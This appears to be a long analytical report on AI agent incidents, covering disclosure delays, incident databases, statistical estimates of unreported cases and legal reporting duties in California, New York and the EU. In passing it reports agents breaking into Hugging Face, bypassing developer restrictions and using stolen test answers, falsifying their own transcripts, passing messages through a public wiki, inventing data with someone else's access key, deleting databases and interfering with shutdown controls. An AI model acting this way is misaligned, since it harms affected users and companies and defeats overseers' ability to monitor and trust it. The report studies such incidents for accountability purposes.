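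The published accounts leave out most of what an investigator would want. Manifold found that companies had not fully disclosed 92% of the core details it looked for about each agent's set-up, including the model and version, standing instructions and reasoning settings. The accounts fully explained the root cause of only 24% of the incidents (about 14) and identified the exact model and version in only 12% (about seven). Investigators could therefore seldom tell from public accounts whether two incidents had the same cause.

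The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that this was far too long. He added that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to fix the weakness. Publishing a flaw before fixing it can help attackers, but this risk is greater for a security flaw in a company's network than for an invented murder tip, which gives an attacker little to exploit. OpenAI's new framework allows the company to publish a case before it has fully corrected the behaviour.

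### Why the delays look too short

A collection of published incidents can't include those that are still secret. For recent events, this leaves only the ones that companies disclosed quickly.

Suppose that ten incidents happen every month for a year, and that companies disclose four of each month's ten after one month and the other six after nine months. The true median delay is nine months, because 72 of the 120 incidents take that long. If someone compiles all published incidents at the end of December, the list includes the 44 incidents from January to November that companies disclosed after one month, but only the 18 from January to March that took nine months. The median delay among those 62 incidents is one month.

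The same effect must be present in Manifold's figure. An incident that happened after 21 August 2026 could be in the ledger on 30 October only if it was disclosed in under 70 days. Incidents that companies never disclose have no delay to measure, so they never enter the median. Seventy days is therefore the typical delay among incidents made public by the end of October, and the typical delay among all incidents is probably longer. Statisticians can partly correct for late disclosure, but not for incidents that are never disclosed.

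### Why disclosures arrive in batches

Counts of incidents by publication date can rise sharply even when agents' behaviour hasn't changed. OpenAI's six September cases had happened, or come to its attention, over nearly a year, but a chart by publication date would show them all on one day. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that it had often waited until it could report several instances together, or had added them to the documentation for a new model. OpenAI also warned that the reports don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

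Scandals can also produce batches of cases. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to start its review, which produced the July cases and, after it widened, the October ones. The wiki story led volunteers to search for more sites and OpenAI to promise its framework. Much of the public record from the second half of 2026 therefore goes back to two discoveries, so not every new case is independent evidence that agents were getting worse.

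Plotting incidents by when they happened removes some of this distortion, but not all. A review can only find incidents in records that still exist, and these are usually recent, so an apparent increase towards the present may reflect which transcripts the company kept.

Missing recent cases make delays look shorter, but batches make them look longer, because when a company clears a backlog, many old incidents enter the collection together, each with a long delay. The case of the lakes added a delay of more than 300 days. If OpenAI had kept it secret, the average published delay would have been shorter, making the company look faster to disclose. A rising median can therefore be a sign that companies are being more open about old incidents, so it isn't enough on its own to show whether disclosure is improving.

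### What this suggests about customer use

Later reviews uncovered the largest group of incidents in Manifold's ledger. Such a review requires someone who has the transcripts, can search all of them and has a reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic meet these conditions for their own evaluations and training, but even there they took months to find some incidents.

When customers run agents, one party usually has the records and another has the reason to search them. The developer has the expertise and could compare many customers, but it usually keeps API transcripts for only 30 days. Anthropic took 72 days to find the murder tip, and OpenAI took about seven months to find the lake upload. The customer may have kept its own logs, but it has no particular reason to reread the record of a task that seems to have gone well.

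The lake case would have seemed to go well, because the answer was correct and came with a citation. Another of OpenAI's six cases began with a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model used somebody else's exposed access key, failed to get the figures, invented them and presented them as data from the requested source. A customer who received that answer would have had no reason to complain unless they checked the numbers, which looked properly sourced. The key's owner might never have noticed the extra request.

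Customer incidents probably come to light mainly when the damage is obvious. Those incidents may even be easier to observe than ones in a developer's internal work, because many people notice independently when a new model starts deleting files, and none of them needs the developer's permission to talk about it. The reports about GPT-5.6 reached an international database while OpenAI had still not disclosed cases from its own tests that it had discovered in May.

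The public record is a poor guide to less visible failures. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browser history. An unauthorised upload or a borrowed access key would show up in those records. Few such cases are known from customer use, but that is weak evidence that they are rare, since the known cases surfaced when a developer reviewed its own transcripts. The known cases don't show that such failures are common in customer use either, because agents may behave differently in tests.

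## Can unreported incidents be counted?

Epidemiologists estimate how many cases of a disease doctors never report, and biologists estimate how many animals they never caught. They infer the missing number from the overlap between incomplete records, or from a small sample in which someone has counted everything. Several lists of AI incidents could in principle support such an estimate. Most draw on news stories, and the largest list with published figures on where incidents occurred includes very few from before a system's release, so the evidence mainly covers customer use.

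### The lists an estimate could use

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms that deployed AI systems have caused. Anyone can submit a report. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) explains that the database merges news reports about the same event into one incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports.

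Few of these incidents involve agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) classes seven of the 109 incidents added to the database between February and April 2026 as failures of agents or workflow software. The database added 148 more over the next three months, bringing its numbering to 1618, according to a later roundup by Atherton. MIT's charts of the same data class only 2% of incidents as happening before deployment.

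The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software collects its entries. It takes news stories from a commercial feed, groups those about the same event, and uses AI to summarize each event and explain why it was included. In mid-November 2026 it held about 19,027 incidents and hazards, covering all kinds of AI.

Two smaller lists cover only agents. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. The incidents include deleted databases, intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. ITWeb doesn't give the database's sources or its rule for inclusion.

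Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* covers disclosed events in which an agent was the actor, the target or an important source. Its curators search incident databases, software vulnerability lists, company write-ups, the press and court filings, and they require a quotation from a source they have retrieved. The registry includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks, but records separately whether anyone was harmed.

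The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, instead looked for incidents in people's posts on X. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or deployer doesn't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap model discarded 94.6% of them. A stronger model scored the remaining 183,420 for evidence of scheming, and 895 scored at least 5 out of 9. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained. Some of these involve chatbots rather than agents.

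| List | What it includes | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm from deployed AI | News, through editors and public submissions | Numbered to 1618 by July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Actual or plausible future harm from AI | News, through software | About 19,027 |
| Vienna database | Incidents involving autonomous agents | Not given by ITWeb | 30 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Disclosed events involving agents | Databases, press, companies, courts | Not given in its description |
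| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Apparent scheming or related behaviour | Posts on X, October 2025 to March 2026 | 698 |

Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents and METR's list of 44 are further candidates.

The count of 698 depends heavily on the pass mark of 5, because 516 of the incidents scored exactly that. A pass mark of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a pass mark of 7 would have left 30. On 52 test posts, the model's scores agreed with those of two human experts slightly better than the experts' scores agreed with each other. That supports the scoring, but doesn't measure how many relevant posts the search terms or the cheap model missed. The method also can't detect incidents that nobody posted about.

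### Entries that aren't incidents

The company Rubrik published research warning that businesses were adopting agents faster than they could control them. The OECD's monitor has an entry on it, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*, and classes it as a hazard on the grounds that the article reports no actual harm but raises credible concerns about the future. The monitor also logged a Federal Reserve report in which market participants named AI as a risk, and an Indian contract for intelligence satellites. Another OECD entry, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), is about agents in general, and its summary doesn't mention a particular event.

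The monitor's definition of a hazard is broad enough to allow such entries, so quoting 19,027 as a number of incidents would be a mistake.

The same list can also undercount. The monitor created a single entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for press coverage of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of nearly 700 cases. An analyst who counts entries therefore gives a vendor's forecast the same weight as several hundred reported cases.

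In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which their software estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Three of the entries combined many cases.

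### Capture-recapture

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can catch some, mark them and release them. If half the fish in a second catch carry a mark, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. *Capture-recapture* applies this reasoning to any two incomplete samples. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software.

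With lists of incidents, appearing on the first list takes the place of the mark. Suppose an analyst has two lists that use the same definition and cover the same year (all the numbers in this example are invented):

1. After removing duplicates, the analyst counts n₁ = 60 incidents on list A and n₂ = 30 on list B.
2. Comparing them one by one, the analyst finds that m = 15 incidents are on both.
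3. List A therefore contains 15 of the 30 incidents on list B, or half.
4. If list A also contains half of all other incidents, the total is 60 / 0.5 = 120.

In symbols, m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, so N ≈ n₁n₂/m. This simple version tends to overestimate when the overlap is small and fails completely when it is zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

For the example, N = (61 × 31)/16 − 1, or about 117. The two lists together contain 60 + 30 − 15 = 75 distinct incidents, which leaves about 42 on neither list.

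The estimate is less precise than it looks. The usual formula for its variance is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

which here gives about 293, and so a standard error of about 17. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 84 to 151, so the number of missing incidents could be anywhere from about 9 to 76. That range allows only for chance, and assumes that everything else about the lists is right.

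### How the overlap can mislead

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Situation | List A | List B | On both | Distinct incidents | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 30 | 15 | 75 | 117 | 42 |
| Both lists follow the same news, so ten more match | 60 | 30 | 25 | 65 | 72 | 7 |
| The lists specialise in different kinds of incident | 60 | 30 | 5 | 85 | 314 | 229 |
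| The analyst overlooks five of the 15 matches | 60 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 171 | 91 |
| The analyst removes ten false entries from list A | 50 | 30 | 15 | 65 | 98 | 33 |

Lists that draw on the same news stories overlap too much, which makes them look nearly complete. This is a serious problem for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, since both depend on the press. Both include the deletion of a database at PocketOS, which makes rental management software. The loss caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The overlap is some evidence of how widely journalists covered the case, but very little evidence of how many less publicized deletions both lists missed.

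Matching incidents between the two lists is also difficult. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. If one list describes a deleted customer database without naming the company or the agent, an analyst may fail to recognise the same incident on the other list and so overestimate the total.

Even lists with no common sources can overlap too much, because dramatic incidents are more likely to reach every list. Suppose there are 100 dramatic incidents and 1,000 quiet ones, and each of two lists independently includes 80% of the dramatic ones and 10% of the quiet ones. On average, each list will have 180 incidents, with 74 on both. Chapman's formula then gives a total of about 436, when the true total is 1,100.

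An analyst who could separate the two groups would get a much more accurate estimate. They would estimate 100 dramatic incidents and 926 quiet ones, for a total of 1,026. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) similarly divides incidents by period or region, and combines several reporting systems.

Having more than two lists also helps the analyst test whether the lists are independent. With two, the analyst knows how many incidents are on A only, on B only and on both, but the estimate uses all three numbers and leaves none for the test. Three lists give seven such numbers, enough to notice that incidents on A turn up on B unusually often. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) deals with lists that aren't independent.

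Adding more lists doesn't help count incidents that could never appear on any of them. If an agent uploads a file to a public site and neither the user nor the site's owner notices, no journalist or user can write about it. Adding a thousand such incidents to the original example would leave the estimate at 117. The method therefore estimates only the incidents that could have reached at least one list, and these may be a small part of the total.

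### Why the method hasn't given a figure for AI

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. The existing lists can at least show what would go wrong.

At least three of the seven agent failures that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026 also seem to be among the 698 that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected. In one, a coding agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code for Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. In another, Google's Antigravity deleted everything on a user's D: drive. The third appears to be Claude Code's deletion of DataTalks.Club's servers and database.

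Putting 698, 7 and 3 into Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 1,400 incidents. Two more matches would reduce the estimate to about 930, and there could well be more matches, since *Scheming in the wild* describes only some of its incidents individually.

Neither number is reliable. The lists use different definitions and cover different periods. PocketOS lost its database in April, after the collection of posts had ended on 12 March. The researchers classified an agent's conduct as scheming-related based on a screenshot, while the incident database covers harm or near harm. The cases known to appear on both lists also attracted attention, and that kind of overlap lowers an estimate.

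### Checking a list against a fuller count

A more direct method is to count every incident in a small group and check how many were already on the ordinary list of reported incidents. Suppose 20 companies let reviewers examine all their agents' transcripts for a month. The reviewers find 50 incidents, three of which the companies had already reported. The reporting rate is 6%, so 94% of the incidents went unreported.

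The method needs a nearly complete count and 20 companies that resemble the rest. Companies that volunteer for such a study probably keep better records and report more than average. A random sample of transcripts could replace the complete count, but the sample would have to be very large to include rare incidents.

Self-driving cars provide the closest published comparison for AI. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and to report their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. Each month, the database recorded zero to four incidents, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

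The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month into phases, such as rapid expansion or a stable level of incidents. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

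The two counts cover different sets of crashes, so dividing four by 22 would not give a reporting rate. The state records minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that a person was supervising. The comparison still shows that a count based on press reports can be a poor guide to whether incidents are rising or falling, even in an industry that journalists watch closely. An agent's mistake inside a company is harder for journalists to find out about than a car crash on a public street.

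### Correcting for delay

The 70-day median in Manifold's ledger is based on incidents that are already public. If delays follow a stable pattern, an analyst can estimate how many recent incidents will become public later. Let F(d) be the share of eventually reported incidents that become public within d days of happening. If a list holds n incidents that happened d days ago, the expected final number is n / F(d).

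Abraham and colleagues estimated such a pattern for self-driving cars. The mean delay was 170 days, but the curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days, with 59% of incidents arriving within 30 days and 88% within a year. If the database held ten incidents from a day 30 days ago, the final count for that day would be about 10 / 0.59, or 17.

Epidemiologists have corrected AIDS case counts for reporting delays, and *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) applies this kind of correction to computer security. Delays vary by type of incident, so an analyst can't apply the delay curve for one type to another. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day.

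The assumption of stable delays fits agent incidents poorly because developers often publish them in batches. Database editors can also distort the delays by adding old cases. In early 2026, Atherton searched news sources in south-eastern Europe for incidents the AI Incident Database had missed, and added cases from as far back as 2023. Someone fitting a curve to the dates would see delays of two or three years that were unrelated to how quickly the events became public.

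### Asking the organisations that run agents

A survey can find incidents that deployers know about but have told nobody. Suppose researchers choose 500 deployers at random from a register of 20,000, and these deployers admit to 60 incidents in the past year, three of which they had made public. Each sampled deployer represents 40 on the register, so the estimate is 2,400 known incidents, of which 120 were public. This puts underreporting at 95% of the incidents deployers know about, and leaves out any they don't know about.

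The register may be the hardest part, because nobody has a complete list of organisations that use agents. Large users also have an outsized effect on the estimate. If one company accounted for 30 of the 60 incidents, sampling a different company instead could halve the estimate.

Respondents may be reluctant to admit incidents, but researchers can protect them with a coin toss. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes means there was an incident. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other ten come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of organisations had an incident. This method has a larger margin of error than asking directly, and it estimates how many organisations had an incident but not how many each had.

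Survey questions have to be about events. In Forrester's Security Survey 2026, cited by ITWeb, 49% of security decision-makers named agentic AI as a concern. That figure measures worry and is compatible with almost any number of incidents.

### The gap in drug safety and road crashes

Researchers have measured underreporting in medicine many times. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also concludes from healthcare's experience that voluntary reporting misses incidents and produces data that are hard to compare.

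The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2023 that US police never hear about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone. A single percentage for all crashes would hide this difference.

Applying one of these percentages to AI agents would give a total that depends almost entirely on the percentage chosen, and none of them is based on data about agents. Suppose the lists hold 75 known incidents. If 94% of incidents went unreported, the total would be 75 / 0.06, or 1,250. The 60% figure for property damage would give 188, and a guess of 99% would give 7,500.

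Underreporting rates for agent incidents probably differ from those in medicine and driving. Doctors have dedicated reporting schemes and are trained in what to look for. A patient with a rash or a driver with a dented car knows that something has happened. With agents, sometimes neither the user nor the victim knows, which would make underreporting worse. Underreporting could be lower for obvious damage, such as deleted files, because users can post about it immediately.

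Agent incidents also vary in kind. A deleted database, an unauthorised upload and an attack during an internal test are discovered in different ways, and each probably has its own reporting rate. The figures from medicine and road safety are good evidence that large gaps can persist for decades in fields that take reporting seriously, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the gap for agents.

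### A count without a denominator

Even a complete count would not by itself show how dangerous agents are. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents combines how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how much of the harm someone records:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share recorded

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But the number of posts doesn't measure how much people used agents. If use had grown by a hypothetical factor of three, and people had become 1.7 times as likely to post about an incident, the count would have risen 5.1-fold without agents becoming any less reliable. The researchers acknowledge that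 greater use, or more attention to well-documented cases, could have contributed.

The OECD monitor instead measures incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events, and reports that this share has fallen. The share could fall just because companies launched more products in the same month, so it isn't a rate of harm either.

Agent incident rates can use at least three units: runs, tool calls and hours of operation. The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose agent A completes 1,000 runs of ten tool calls each, agent B completes 100 runs of 1,000 calls each, and both cause two incidents. B's incident rate is ten times A's per run (2% against 0.2%) but a tenth of A's per tool call (0.002% against 0.02%). The per-run comparison would matter to somebody deciding whether to hand over a whole job, but only if the two agents' jobs were similar.

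Public figures for all three units are partial:

- **Runs.** Pistillo and colleagues estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The UK AI Security Institute counted 122 runs in its test, but in conditions unlike ordinary use.
- **Tool calls.** Anthropic's study of customers covered 998,481 calls, a sample whose size says nothing about the total.
- **Agent-hours.** Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working internally at any one time would come to roughly five million agent-hours a week if it held around the clock.

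None of these is a total for customer use, where most of the incidents on the public lists occurred. Download counts for agent tools don't provide one either. Mengesha and colleagues say that for most types of AI harm, data on deployment and use either don't exist or aren't public.

Where direct measurements are missing, they suggest combining partial sources or asking experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate. Giving no estimate is probably right at present for agent incidents in customer use.

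Trends are easier to estimate than totals. If a list always includes 5% of incidents, the number of incidents doubles whenever the number on the list does, even if nobody knows that the share is 5%. But this only works if the share stays constant, and the transcript reviews, new disclosure policy and volunteer searches of 2026 almost certainly raised it.

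## Which incidents must be reported to a regulator?

A legal duty to report could produce steadier counts than public lists do, because companies would no longer choose which cases to reveal. In July 2025, only China and the European Union (EU) had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The American and European laws don't cover most known agent incidents, many of which happened in developers' evaluations and did little measurable harm.

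| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
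| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office of the European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

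Illinois's SB 315 sets the same condition for reporting an incident as the California and New York laws. In California and New York, a developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

A developer with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million under the EU's 3% rule, compared with $1 million for the same failure in California. The two American laws fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would still have to report its incidents, but it would not face these fines if it didn't.

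China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require providers to notify the authorities of illegal content and of users who break the law with the service. They do not clearly require a report when an agent exceeds its instructions but produces no illegal content and is not used to break the law.

### What counts as critical in California

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public archive of AI legislation, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

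- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

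A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

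*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments narrowed this definition so that weight theft and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report it. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also covers weight theft that only damages property.

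Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so none of the three definitions covers an event that the others exclude. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination.

### Deadlines that start with discovery

California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident, but SB 53 doesn't define that word. New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that it did, according to the National Law Review. If staff found alarming transcripts on 1 March and confirmed what happened on 20 March, New York's deadline could be 4 March. California's would be 4 April if "discovering" an incident means confirming it.

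Neither law limits how long a developer may take to discover an incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false murder tip after 81 days. Nobody found the tip for the first 72 days, so a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery, had one applied, would have shortened the delay by only six days. A developer that stores no transcripts for a customer may never discover that customer's incidents, so the deadline may never start.

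### Did the Hugging Face break-in qualify?

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a statement from the office saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

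Neither statement, as quoted, works through the definition, but most of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and either act would satisfy the conduct requirement for a catastrophic risk. But they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so none of the categories that require harm applies.

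Deception requires no harm, and here Arnold and Llerena are less certain than the state. They take the conditions one at a time:

1. **Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. They may also simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
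2. **No evaluation designed to elicit it.** The break-in began in an evaluation, but one that measured hacking ability in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
3. **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest condition to meet. Greater hacking ability raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this attack was a long way from mass injury.

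SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit. Mission Local describes a much broader exception, in which the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation. That would exclude the break-in.

The evidence on deception has also become stronger since the state gave its answer. Sixteen days after the hearing, the outside investigators reported that agents had put false entries in their own transcripts. A lawyer could now argue that a much larger attack is more likely than anyone had thought, because hundreds of agents attacked a company together and falsified records as they went. The state could reply that the false entries were small in scale and are weak evidence of danger to 50 people. The law gives no measure of a "material" increase in risk, so both positions are defensible.

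Arnold and Llerena make the more basic objection that officials often need the details in a report to know whether an incident involved deception or signalled a greater risk. Under SB 53 the developer must answer these questions first, and if it answers no, officials never get those details.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an interest in this view, since he wrote both bills and was running for Congress when he spoke to Mission Local.

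A company that wrongly decides not to report is unlikely to be caught. SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

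### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Under the Act, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of several harms. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the list:

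- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

A single death must be reported, and so must serious property damage well below $1 billion. But DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised it for this.

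Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, for the developers that sign it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the periods:

| Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
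| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Unlike California's SB 53, the Code covers theft of model weights even if nobody gets hurt. It also requires much more information. A report under SB 53 needs the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Under the Code, the first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence and the company's response. The provider must then update it every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The provider must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and report related patterns such as near misses.

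OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. The break-in best fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has signed the full Code, but the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't list cyberattacks, so a developer that hadn't signed could argue that a break-in with little damage doesn't qualify.

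Article 55 might not cover an attack by an unreleased model alone. According to The Next Web, its duties begin once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to a research model it had never released. But the agents also ran on a second model, which Arnold and Llerena identify as GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, its part in the attack could be enough for Article 55 to apply.

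As act legal points out, the Code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. That should cover tests of a model before it goes on the market, but it doesn't clearly cover a research model that the company never intends to sell. California's SB 53 doesn't have this gap because it covers frontier models whether or not anyone outside the company can use them.

### An EU report without a clear legal basis

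OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The incident therefore fits poorly in both the five-day category for cybersecurity breaches and the 15-day category for serious harm. It is also unknown whether the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had released.

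The legal basis determines whether the report was late. If the wiki episode was a cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it. If it was a serious incident outside the Code's categories, the only standard is "without undue delay", which is hard to apply while the Commission withholds the filing date. If it was not a serious incident, no deadline applied.

OpenAI may have reported the episode without being sure it had to. The Commission has been able to fine providers under these rules since August 2026, and it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a developer in doubt has good reason to file. In California, the same developer would risk at most $1 million, under a definition that the state interprets narrowly.

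### Article 73 and the Omnibus

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. It gives their providers 15 days to notify a national authority of a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* adds that authorities can restrict or withdraw a product and publicise their enforcement actions.

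The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents was due to take effect in August 2026, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review that month, gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

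The delay to the requirements for high-risk systems probably postpones Article 73 in practice as well. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and an authority would struggle to enforce it against anyone until the rules that define those systems apply. The formal position is less clear, because Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the delayed requirements, so the delay doesn't automatically apply to it. Article 55's timetable has not changed.

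Article 73 will leave out many agent incidents even once it applies. A general office assistant or coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, so the loss of a customer's database would not have to be reported under it. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, for fundamental rights, the Commission's draft guidance counts only significant interference on a large scale. Discrimination by a recruitment agent could therefore qualify if it were systematic, but not if it affected only one applicant.

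### Several agents, or another company's agent

The draft guidance on Article 73 also assumes that a single system causes each incident, according to Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They give the example of pricing programs at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up although nobody had told them to coordinate. Each provider could truthfully say that its product had worked as intended.

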